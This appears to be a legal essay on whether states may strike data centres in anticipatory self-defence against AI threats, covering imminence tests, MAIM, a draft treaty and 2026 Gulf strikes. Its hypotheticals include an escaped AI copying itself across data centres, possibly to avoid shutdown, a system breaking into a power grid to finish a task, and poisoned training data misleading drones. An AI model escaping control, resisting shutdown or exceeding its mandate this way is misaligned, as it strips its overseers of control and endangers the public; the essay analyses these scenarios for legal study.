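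Roscini argues that an AI system's bare report of a 90 per cent likelihood of attack would probably not be enough. The system should at least give the grounds for its conclusion. If it reports that a foreign military has issued an order and cites an intercepted message, officials can examine the message. They should not rely only on the system's account of its reasoning, because an AI model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached the answer.

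Having a human approve the strike does not solve the problem by itself. Roscini warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, which can turn an official into a "rubber stamp". An official who has two minutes to review thousands of pages of analysis can exercise little judgement. Roscini wants people to be able to interrupt a defensive operation if they find an error, if a peaceful alternative appears, or if the Security Council takes effective action. For a strike that takes six hours to prepare, A could meet this condition by rechecking the evidence shortly before the aircraft release their weapons.

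### Automatic responses to attacks

Automation helps little with an air strike, because most of the delay comes from the aircraft rather than the decision. It makes much more sense for a one-minute cyber response, which lets A rely on evidence of an attack already under way instead of a forecast.

Grimal and Sundaram (2017), in *Cyber Warfare and Autonomous Self-Defence*, expected computer networks to defend themselves automatically in this way and perhaps to anticipate attacks as well. They acknowledged that this was still partly theoretical and that identifying the attacker would be a major difficulty. An estimated one million hijacked computers were used in the 2007 attacks on Estonia. A system that automatically disabled the machines sending the traffic would have harmed their unwitting owners but not the organisers.

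Stroppa distinguishes between defences that work inside a state's own network, such as firewalls, and those that act on computers outside it. She doubts that autonomous systems can judge whether an operation is grave enough to be an armed attack, whether a state is responsible, or whether force is necessary and proportionate. If a system gets this wrong and responds with force, the state using it violates the ban on force. She would keep some human control over these decisions but thinks states could cautiously automate retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts.

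Her view of what the technology can do may also be too pessimistic now, but her distinction remains useful. If a false alarm leads A's software to disconnect one of A's own substations, A suffers a short blackout, but A may start a war if the software responds by destroying the cooling equipment in B's data centre.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

In July 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a mistake of this kind might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree.

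The law on mistaken self-defence is undeveloped. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state has a right of self-defence only if there really is an armed attack, so a mistaken use of force is unlawful however careful the state was. Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a limited exception for an "honest and objectively reasonable" mistake in "on-the-spot defensive reactions". He ties the exception to the urgency required by the Caroline formula.

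This exception fits a ship's captain with a few minutes to decide much better than a government planning a strike on a data centre. A has six hours to check its intelligence and try other measures. The more its decision resembles ordinary planning, the weaker its claim to the captain's excuse.

It may also be unclear whether A was mistaken. Suppose A intercepts an order to attack and strikes first. If the order turns out to have been part of a training exercise, A made a mistake of fact. If the order was real but B's government would have cancelled it an hour later, A was right about the facts and wrong only about the future. After the strike, it may be impossible to find out what B would have done.

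Automatic weapons complicate matters further, because the important human decisions may have taken place months before the mistake. The small legal literature on such accidents includes three scenarios about armed underwater drones:

- **A faulty system.** State A's drones mistake two of State B's warships, which are passing lawfully through A's waters, for attackers and sink them.
- **A poisoned system.** B secretly corrupts the data on which A trains its drones. They mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship and fire on it and on a naval centre in C.
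- **Two systems that provoke each other.** A's drones use sonar to examine B's drones, which jam the signal. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones respond by sinking them.

If states need only act in good faith and with reasonable care, A might not be responsible for the first accident, provided that it had trained and tested the drones properly. A would have to prove that it had done so, and it might still owe compensation. Under one proposal, a careful state would also let friendly hackers attack the system, test it against rival AI systems and require very high confidence in its performance before deploying it. A state that had done all this would probably have discovered the fault.

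In the second scenario, A would have a weak case if B had corrupted the data before A's final tests, because good tests should have revealed the problem. If B hacked the drones after the tests despite strong security, A could plead force majeure, meaning that the event was beyond its control. But a state cannot use that excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Some would say that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons accepts the risk of hacking.

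The third accident is hard to excuse on either side. So many states are developing such drones that A and B should both have expected theirs to meet others and tested how they would respond. The same applies to automatic cyber defences. If A's software treats a scan of its network as an attack, and B's software treats A's reply as an attack, the two systems could retaliate against each other several times before anyone in either government notices.

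Even if A is excused, the state it mistakenly hit with missiles may want to fire back. In the poisoned-system scenario, C would have no need to use force if it believed A's explanation. To convince C, A would have to contact it immediately and perhaps show it the drones' records, which is difficult for a government that treats its evidence as secret.

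## AI infrastructure under the three tests

State A might want to bomb a data centre in State B for several different reasons. B may be training an AI system that A fears will give B lasting dominance. B's system may be preparing a cyber attack. An AI system may have escaped its developer's control and be copying itself from server to server, though it has harmed no one yet. Or an AI system may already have caused deaths in A, and A may expect more attacks.

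The table applies the three accounts of imminence to each case. It assumes that A's only weapon against the system is an air strike that takes six hours to prepare, and that the attack A fears would be grave enough to be an armed attack. A "yes" means only that the attack is imminent. A would still have to identify an attacker and show that force was necessary and proportionate.

| Situation | Caroline formula, read literally | Last window of opportunity | Bethlehem factors |
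|---|---|---|---|
| B trains a system that may give it dominance | No | No, because B has not committed itself to an attack | No, because A can name no probable or intended attack |
| B's AI is preparing a cyber attack | Not until it is too late for an air strike | Yes, once B is clearly committed and A has no later chance | Probably yes if B intends the attack, but the factors may not apply to attacks by states |
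| An escaped system is copying itself and has harmed no one | No | Probably no: A may be losing its last chance, but nobody is committed to an attack | Probably no |
| A system has caused deaths and A expects more attacks | Yes while the attacks continue; unclear during a lull | Yes if someone is committed to continuing; unclear if nobody directs the system | Probably yes if someone intends the attacks |

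### A rival trains a system for dominance

A strike on B's training run fails all three tests. Training a large system takes weeks or months, so A has time to deliberate and cannot meet the Caroline formula. Under the last-window reading, A could argue that it will never be able to resist B once training ends. That might satisfy the last-chance condition, but B would still have to finish the system, find that it worked and decide to attack A with it, as Iraq would have had to with a bomb from Osirak. Under the Bethlehem factors, the possible harm is enormous, but that does not make up for the lack of an identified attack.

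Dominance is also not in itself an armed attack. B might use its system to become so rich and inventive that A lost most of its influence, even though B used no force against anyone. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the UN Charter for dealing inadequately with military preparations in peacetime. Even if that is right, the gap does not give other states a right to bomb those preparations.

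The American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They asked whether the United States could sabotage China's AI development, and concluded that this development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force. The United States therefore could not respond in self-defence.

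The answer might change if A knew what B planned to do with the finished system. Suppose A obtains a copy of an order for B's navy to sink A's missile submarines on the day training ends, using the new system to find them. B is then committed to an attack, and if A could not stop it once training was over, the last-window reading might allow A to strike the data centre beforehand. A would rely on the order to justify the strike, and on the training run only to show why it could not wait.

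### A state's AI prepares a cyber attack

If B's system is only mapping A's grid and collecting software flaws, B gains a capability, but that does not meet any of the three tests. A may struggle to tell this activity from ordinary spying, since both begin with a break-in.

Suppose instead that on Monday A intercepts B's order to black out A's cities at noon on Friday. The Caroline formula, read literally, again rules out a strike until it is too late. Under the last-window reading, B is already committed on Monday, but A need not start preparing a strike until about six on Friday morning, so A must spend most of the week looking for alternatives. The Bethlehem factors lead to roughly the same date, because they include the chance of a better opportunity later.

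The result is less clear if B has told the system to attack as soon as it is ready. B has no further decision to make, which strengthens A's case under the last-window reading, but A cannot tell when its last chance to act will come. A would need evidence of the system's progress, for example that it already controlled most of the substations it needed.

It is unclear whether the Bethlehem factors apply to another state's army. If they do, and A follows Britain's version of them, they might be more useful here because they would not require a date.

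### An escaped system copies itself

Suppose a system breaks out of its developer's test environment on Monday and copies itself to one data centre in B. By Tuesday it is running in five data centres, and by Friday in sixty. A strike on Monday might stop it, but a strike on Friday could destroy only a few copies. The argument that A will soon lose its last chance to stop the system is therefore unusually strong on Monday, but that is also when A has the least evidence that the system will ever harm anyone.

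Copying does not show a commitment to attack, because a system might copy itself to avoid being shut down or to get more computing power for a harmless task. It is also doubtful whether a system with no operator can commit an armed attack. Under the Bethlehem factors, A cannot point to earlier attacks, estimate the probability of a future one, or easily show that anyone intends one.

A's case would be stronger if A found the copies on the control computers of its power stations, together with code for burning out transformers. A could then argue that the system had begun to do things that made sense only as part of an attack. Other governments might accept that the danger was imminent but still deny that anyone was attacking A.

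A may not need the right of self-defence here, because B's government probably wants to stop the system too and may consent to A's help.

### A system has caused deaths

A's case is strongest if the system has already attacked. Suppose it cut the power to two of A's cities, 300 people died, and it is now breaking into the controls of a third city's grid. If the operation was grave enough and an attacker was responsible for it, an armed attack has occurred, so even a strict reader of Article 51 would accept that A may use force to stop the rest of the attack.

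The three tests give different results if the attacks stop for a month. On a literal reading of Webster, A again has time to deliberate and must wait until the next attack is close. Under the last-window reading, A must show that somebody is committed to resuming the attacks. The Bethlehem factors help A most, because they include the pattern of earlier attacks.

Deaths alone are not enough, though. Suppose hospitals in A use a system hosted in B to calculate drug doses, and an error in the system kills forty patients. More patients will die if nobody corrects the error, but the cause is a defective product, and the hospitals can stop using it. The case is harder if a system deliberately breaks into A's grid to complete a task, although its developer never wanted it to. Its conduct looks like a campaign of attacks, but A would struggle to show that any person or state was committed to continuing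 them.

### When someone else can switch the system off

Even if an attack is imminent, A may not bomb the data centre if someone else will switch the system off in time. That could be B's government, the company that runs the AI system, or the cloud provider that rents out the machines. A need not make a request that would obviously fail, but it must consider who could act in the time available.

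The company that operates a data centre may have its headquarters in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes such companies as jurisdictional "hooks". A government can claim authority over a company headquartered in its territory and try to use that authority to influence what happens in the company's data centres abroad. Whether the government gains real control depends on its power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

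If a cloud company from A runs the building in B, A should normally order the company to disconnect the system before considering force. If the company is from a third country, C, A can ask C's government to give the order. Either call may take minutes, while A's air strike takes six hours. If B forbids the company to comply, that would help A show that B was unwilling to stop the attack.

The effect on A's case differs between the four situations:

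- **Training for dominance.** A has no right of self-defence to begin with, so a refusal to stop training does not create one.
- **A planned cyber attack.** If B's army runs its own data centre, a request would warn the attacker, and A can more easily show that force is necessary. If B rents machines from a foreign company, that company might be able to cut them off without B's help.
- **An escaped system.** The host state and the cloud providers have good reason to cooperate. A provider can delete copies in many buildings without killing anyone, while an air strike on one building leaves the other copies running.
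- **A system that has caused deaths.** A provider that disconnects the system removes A's right to strike, unless other copies can continue the attack. If B blocks the shutdown while people are dying, A's case for force becomes much stronger.

A may also have to share some of its intelligence. A company is unlikely to shut down a large customer just because a foreign government asks, and B will want to know why it should cut power to one of its own businesses. If A could have persuaded them by showing them an intercepted message but kept it secret, its claim that it had no alternative to force is weak.

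### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some proposals for managing advanced AI assume that states would attack AI projects long before those projects harmed anyone. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. The name is an analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

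*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. The state might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, the paper argues, none will risk a bid for an AI monopoly, and they will have a reason to negotiate instead.

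The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A state would respond first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyber attacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. If those failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The gradual escalation is meant to give the rival repeated chances to back down.

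Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Most of the published criticism concerns whether mutual sabotage would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify a strike. They also point out that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale".

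*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project. (MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.) Developers can restore a copy saved before the sabotage, and no single attack is likely to reach all of their chips. Even Stuxnet, by MIRI's account, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly.

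Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think governments are unlikely to go to war over AI. They think such a war is more likely to start because a leading state wants to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than because a rival wants to prevent one. A state that attacked others to stay ahead would have an even weaker claim to self-defence than a rival trying to prevent a monopoly.

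### Is the threat coercion or self-defence?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique of MAIM, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They also warn that a state with poor intelligence may strike too soon, and they doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival, since a state that stops its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged.

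Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance. They argue that the RAND objection "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war. They call sabotage a potentially proportionate response to a rival trying to become strong enough to escape nuclear deterrence.

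This is a serious strategic argument, because a state whose submarines and missiles no longer deterred anyone would have reason to be afraid, and promises of peaceful intentions would do little to reassure it. Legally, the argument fails at the first step, because self-defence requires an armed attack and a bid for dominance is not one. The Charter has no category called "act of war", and the balance of power is not a separate ground for using force. Keeping up with a rival is one of the "perceived security interests" that the International Court of Justice has excluded from Article 51.

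The reply also cannot rely on proportionality, because there is no armed attack against which to measure the response.

A threat can be unlawful even if nobody carries it out. Article 2(4) bans threats of force, and the International Court of Justice held in its nuclear weapons opinion that a threat is unlawful if the force itself would be. A government might therefore break the law just by announcing that it would bomb any data centre where AIs were designing their successors. The RAND objection should be narrowed to threats of force, since economic sanctions are also coercive and are usually lawful.

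The speed of an intelligence recursion also complicates the case for force. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. But they would also have time to negotiate, impose sanctions and go to the Security Council, so force would be hard to justify as necessary. If the recursion took only days, the case for urgency would be stronger, but a foreign government might not notice it before it was over.

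RAND researchers have since proposed other ways to reduce the danger. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If such measures would protect a state well enough, they count against any claim that force is its only choice.

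Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as governments understand the danger. States may come to accept sabotage, but a prediction about future law does not give a legal defence to a state that strikes today.

### Sabotage below the level of force

A state does not need to rely on the right of self-defence for sabotage that falls short of a use of force. The table gives the likely legal position of each step in MAIM's escalation.

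| Step | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Spying on the project | No general ban, though the methods used may break other rules |
| Corrupting training data or software | Usually below the level of force, but may be unlawful intervention |
| Cyber attack that destroys chips or cooling equipment | Probably a use of force, so it needs a justification such as self-defence |
| Missile strike on a data centre or its power plant | A use of force |
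| Military attack on targets unrelated to AI | A use of force, and not aimed at the source of the danger |

Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which a saboteur secretly alters the data an AI system learns from, is unlikely to be a use of force. States have long used sabotage in peacetime. German agents blew up two million tons of war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. According to Corn and Jensen, the United States also supplied the Soviet Union with rigged software that eventually caused a pipeline disaster in the 1980s. The harbour attack plainly involved force in the modern sense, and the pipeline sabotage may have, so a long history of sabotage does not make every kind of it lawful.

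Below the level of force, the main restriction is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide. Corn and Jensen treat the saboteur's intended outcome as crucial. The United States might be coercing China if it poisoned data to dictate China's choices, but perhaps not if it ran a carefully limited operation that only slowed China's progress.

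This creates a problem for MAIM, because its purpose is to change what a rival decides to do. A covert operation that makes a model worse is easier to justify under Corn and Jensen's approach, but it does not deter a rival that has not noticed it. Once the saboteur tells its rival to stop the project or suffer more damage, the operation looks much more like unlawful intervention.

A state could try to justify such an intervention as a countermeasure, but only if its rival had broken the law first. Corn and Jensen think AI research is usually lawful, so this justification would rarely be available.

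Governments also disagree on whether a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. France holds that it can. Britain has declined to accept that such a rule exists, as Lawfare explains, and relies instead on a broad version of the rule against intervention. France might therefore consider the poisoning of a model in a French data centre unlawful even if it coerced nobody.

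Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM would work even if nobody could identify the saboteur. Anonymity may be useful to a spy agency, but it is incompatible with the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council. A government that destroys a data centre's cooling system and then denies involvement has not made the self-defence claim it would need to justify the attack.

### Protective Actions in a draft treaty

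In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He wrote in *Time* that states in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI staff turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

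Article XII would authorise "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone who broke these limits to develop superintelligence. A member could act if it had credible evidence that a state or other actor was conducting such activities or "imminently intends to conduct" them. The target need not be a member of the treaty.

The article requires any action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not use the action to change a regime or take territory, and must publish what they are targeting and what would make them stop. The treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action, but a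 member may act before that review.

Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The law of self-defence requires an armed attack to be imminent, but the draft applies "imminently" to work aimed at superintelligence, so it is enough that someone is about to begin that work. A member could strike before a training run had started, even though an armed attack would occur only if the system were trained, became superintelligent and attacked someone. In O'Meara's terms this is preventive self-defence, though the draft calls it pre-emptive.

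Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that the attacks were lawful. They also cite the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, but a group of states cannot give itself those powers by signing a treaty.

### Whom the treaty could bind

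Consent would provide a reasonable legal argument for military action against the treaty's own members. A state can agree to foreign military action on its territory, and some states have done so in advance. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's Assembly has to decide on the intervention, while Article XII would let any member decide for itself.

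Advance consent becomes much more doubtful if the host government objects when the aircraft are on their way. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and states have disputed ever since whether that treaty permitted military force. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can override. Supporters of Article XII could reply that if the host consents, there is no breach. That is plausible for a narrow strike on a site and under conditions that the host has accepted, but less so for an open-ended licence that each member interprets for itself.

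A member could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but the draft would keep it subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Treaties can keep some duties in force after withdrawal, so the coalition could argue that the state's consent survived as well. But consent that a state can never take back amounts to giving up much of the Charter's protection. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions imposed on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those came from the Security Council and did not authorise an attack.

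The treaty could not make a strike against a non-member lawful. A treaty does not bind other states without their consent, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its duties under other treaties. Article XII requires members to promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but a non-member would have made no such promise. If the coalition bombed a non-member's data centres without another legal basis, that state might have suffered an armed attack. It could then claim the right to defend itself and ask its allies for help.

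The coalition could lawfully use force against an outsider if the Security Council authorised it. Under Chapter VII, the Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace even when no armed attack is imminent. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an agreement between them would remove two possible vetoes, but they would still need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council as only one of several steps to try before force, but the Council's approval would be essential for an attack on an outsider that had not threatened anyone with an armed attack.

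### The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

States have already attacked data centres, but not to defend themselves against attack by an AI system. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the drone strikes of 1 March 2026 on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

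These attacks took place during a war that began on 28 February. Iran said the Amazon sites were supporting its enemies' military and intelligence activities. It did not claim that an AI system inside them was about to launch its own attack, so the strikes are not precedents for anticipatory self-defence against AI.

The legal debate has mostly concerned the law of armed conflict, under which a data centre can be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. UNIDIR notes that no public information shows whether these sites were directly contributing to military operations. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes and say there is too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that some commercial data centres may be military targets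 but finds that the public record does not establish that the Amazon strikes were lawful.

The existing war also did not give Iran a general right to use force in the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain. Iran would need a separate justification for attacking either country, even if American forces were using the computers there. UNIDIR warns that this problem could recur, because a state at war may depend on data centres in neutral countries and its enemy may want to strike them.

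The attacks offer some practical guidance on proportionality. Moffet and Travers point out that a bomb cannot hit only particular servers unless they are physically separate from the civilian ones, and that a data centre may run a city's water supply. A fire at a site in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Before bombing B's data centre, A would have to find out whether the services running there had working backups elsewhere.

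## Whether a wider reading of imminence erodes the ban on force

The more loosely State A reads "imminent", the easier it becomes to justify bombing the data centre in State B. Critics of the wider readings worry about what other governments could then do with the same argument. Their case has four steps:

1. Imminence is the main limit on early self-defence that other states can check for themselves.
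2. A wider reading replaces a visible fact, an attack about to happen, with the striking state's own forecast.
3. Any state that claims the wider right also gives it to its rivals.
4. States could therefore use force against almost any capability they fear.

Several of the best-known objections to the Bethlehem principles concern other issues, such as the rights of the host state, and would be unaffected if all four steps failed.

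### The 2013 exchange over Bethlehem's principles

In 2013 the *American Journal of International Law* published a set of replies to Bethlehem's *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (2012). In one of them, *Dangerous Departures*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, rejects the whole project. Bethlehem had written his principles because he thought governments fighting armed groups lacked clear rules, which O'Connell calls a "misconception". If the law was already clear, Bethlehem was proposing to change it, and states that had never agreed to the change had no reason to accept it.

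Wilmshurst and Wood (2013), in *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors*, were more measured. Both had been legal advisers at the British Foreign Office, where Wood was Bethlehem's predecessor. They noted that the principles drew on a mix of personal and official views, and objected to Bethlehem's account of the British position. He had cited a parliamentary committee's conclusion, and they would have preferred him to cite the foreign secretary's careful answer to it, which essentially repeated Lord Goldsmith's April 2004 statement ruling out force against more remote threats.

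Which of the two British documents lawyers quote matters for erosion, because they prove custom partly by quoting official statements. If they quote the looser one often enough, it can start to look like the law. Wilmshurst and Wood cite the Bellman in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, who believes that whatever he says three times is true.

Dire Tladi, who worked for South Africa's foreign ministry, objected to Principle 12, under which a state may use force on the territory of a host that is unable to stop an armed group. In *The Nonconsenting Innocent State*, Tladi (2013) asks what justifies this when the host did not commit the attack and it cannot be attributed to the host. Better evidence about timing would not answer him, because even if A proved that a private company's system would attack at noon, A would still be bombing a country that had done nothing wrong. In a later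 postscript to lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law, Tladi accepted that force at the host's invitation is generally lawful, but argued that self-defence against non-state actors without that invitation undermines sovereignty.

Rona and Wala (2013), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, were concerned with the right to life and how much due process a state owes people before it kills them. In the data-centre case, those people would include the night-shift technicians, who may know nothing about an attack.

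Bethlehem wanted neutral principles that would apply however strong or weak a state was, but Michael Glennon thought Bethlehem's list replaced the practice of all states with the legal opinions of powerful ones. Glennon also thought Bethlehem had mistaken a disagreement among governments for one among scholars. If so, drafting the principles better would not settle it.

Bethlehem (2013), in *Principles of Self-Defense*, replied briefly that he disagreed with much of the criticism but was pleased to have started a public debate.

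O'Connell returned to the subject in 2021, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and called imminence an "illusory standard". O'Meara reports that her paper opposes adopting imminence in any form. On that view, tightening the definition would not help, because the erosion began when lawyers first allowed force against an attack that had not happened. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, observes that arguments for acting first nearly always rely on imminence, sometimes under another name. Both could be right, since lawyers can rely on imminence even if it does not work as a standard.

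### Can other states check whether an attack is imminent?

Satellites and journalists can detect an army massing at a border, so other states need not rely on the threatened state's word. Sometimes the striking state's own account is enough to defeat its claim of imminence. When Israel struck Iraq in 1981, for example, Iraq was still years from having a bomb by the dates Israel gave.

American officials had similar trouble over Soleimani. The Pentagon said he was "actively developing plans to attack American diplomats and service members". President Trump later said the targets were four embassies, and, as O'Meara recounts, even the defence secretary questioned whether any intelligence supported this. Because officials had claimed an attack was imminent, people asked them which attack.

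Imminence is less distinctive than the critics suggest, because other states can also check limits such as necessity and proportionality. The United States objected to the Osirak raid on grounds of necessity, and anyone can inspect the damage after a strike to judge whether it was excessive.

It is also less useful against fast digital attacks, because satellites cannot detect preparations inside a data centre. The best evidence would be an intercepted order or the system's own logs, and A might be the only outsider to have seen either. Still, a government that has to show imminence has to name a specific attack, which other states can then ask about.

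### Forecasts in place of visible facts

Other scholars share the worry about forecasts. O'Meara cites Christine Gray, who doubts that such a broad idea of imminence significantly limits force, and Victor Kattan, who fears that the Bethlehem principles let preventive self-defence in "through the back door". Green, commenting on the British attorney general's 2017 speech, complained of too much "eye-of-the-beholder discretion".

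American documents give some support to the worry that a wider reading of imminence erodes the ban on force. In 2011 the Justice Department wrote that an al-Qaeda leader could pose an "imminent" threat without "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future. After the State Department adopted Bethlehem's approach in 2016, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argued that President Obama had officially adopted the Bush doctrine. Bethlehem answered that the new policy was "some distance, and materially different" from it. O'Meara sides with Bethlehem, mainly because the State Department's lawyer spoke of an imminent "attack" and not just a threat. That one word is weak evidence, though British and Australian officials have rejected force against remote threats more explicitly.

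The reply to the critics is that every reading of imminence involves a forecast. Even a strict reader of Webster has to predict that the attack will go ahead, because soldiers at a border may go home.

But some forecasts require a government to predict much more than others. If state A has intercepted state B's order to black out A's cities on Friday, A has to predict only that B will not cancel the order. If A knows only that B has a system capable of such an attack, A has to predict a decision that nobody has made. The critics' objection is strong against readings that accept the second kind of forecast, but fairly weak against the last-window reading as the Tallinn experts wrote it, because they required evidence of a decision to attack.

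### Whether rivals get the same right

International law gives states the same right of self-defence, whatever their size or form of government. If state A may bomb state B's data centre because B's system might attack, then B may bomb A's data centre because A's system might attack. The only alternative is to reserve this right for selected states, which would contradict the Charter's principle of sovereign equality.

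A rival could easily copy the argument in the American letter of March 2026, which relied on decades of hostile Iranian conduct. Iran could list hostile American conduct from the American-backed coup of 1953 to the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025. By the letter's reasoning, Iran would have had a respectable case for striking American bases before Operation Epic Fury began.

*After Action* (2023) examines how the American drone programme affected the customary law on imminence, and includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine among its cases. When President Putin announced the invasion in February 2022, he cited Article 51. He claimed to be defending two breakaway regions and also warned about what NATO might later do to Russia.

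It would be hard to show that looser American doctrine caused the invasion, since Russia could have found another pretext. A government can also borrow an argument without other states accepting it, and customary law changes only if states generally accept the argument. After the Soleimani strike, South Africa told the Security Council that threats must be "credible, real and objectively verifiable". A state can insist on that standard without endorsing every claim a powerful government makes.

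The more likely damage is that governments lose some of their ability to object when others use force. A state that has bombed a capability it feared will find it awkward to condemn a rival for doing the same, and its allies may stay quiet to avoid embarrassing it.

Glennon's doubt about power also applies here. An equal right to launch air strikes is of little use to a country without long-range aircraft. Cyber operations are cheaper, and AI agents can now do much of the skilled work, so more governments could use a wider right against digital threats than could use the one Israel claimed at Osirak.

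### From a planned attack to a feared capability

A legal test can be flexible about timing and strict about everything else, so the earlier steps do not imply that states could attack any capability they fear. O'Meara's version allows a state to act well before an attack but still requires it to identify one, and the Tallinn experts require the attacker to be clearly committed to attacking. Neither test would let A bomb a data centre merely because the system inside was powerful.

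The language of governments and commentators has nevertheless shifted as the critics predicted. In 2025 Israel used the phrase "last window of opportunity" about stopping a weapon rather than an attack. Feith (2026), a senior Pentagon official during the invasion of Iraq, argued in *“Imminence” Is the Wrong Standard for Iran* that presidents should ask whether a foreign threat poses an "unacceptable risk", which he considers an inherently political judgement.

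Senaratne and Mahingoda describe this kind of change as an "inflation" of the thresholds of imminence and necessity. Their case study is Iran and Israel, and most recent criticism also concerns missiles and reactors. Roscini's 2026 objection to treating an AI system's prediction as proof of a future attack is closer to digital threats, but it concerns AI used by the defender rather than AI as the threat.

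A defender of the wider reading can point out that most international lawyers thought the strikes on Iran unlawful, so the limit survived in legal opinion even though it did not prevent the strikes. That is some comfort, but it also means that the states with the most to gain from a looser rule are acting on it while scholars object.

A wider reading of imminence would probably erode the ban on force more with AI than with nuclear weapons, because far more countries have large data centres than enrich uranium. If capability alone justified an attack, the list of lawful targets would grow every time a company opened a new site or released a better model.

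### A rule that nobody would obey

The strongest practical argument for a wider reading is that no government will accept a blackout in its cities, or worse, because its lawyers advised it to wait. Feith says that anyone who would make the United States wait until an attack is moments away is consigning international law to "irrelevance". In his Lieber Institute article proposing to replace imminence with necessity, Thomas Oakley likewise denies that the *Caroline* standard makes states "absorb the first blow".

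Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, gives a more rigorous version, mainly about domestic criminal law. If force is necessary to stop an attack, also requiring imminence can change the result only by forbidding the only thing that would save the defender.

The argument is valid, but the main difficulty is that it supposes force is necessary. A real government can only believe that it is, and the earlier the government acts, the more chances there are for that belief to be wrong. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, adds that imminence is more than a proxy for necessity, because it reflects the idea that people may use private force only when institutions cannot protect them. For example, a householder who learns that a neighbour plans to kill him next month has to call the police.

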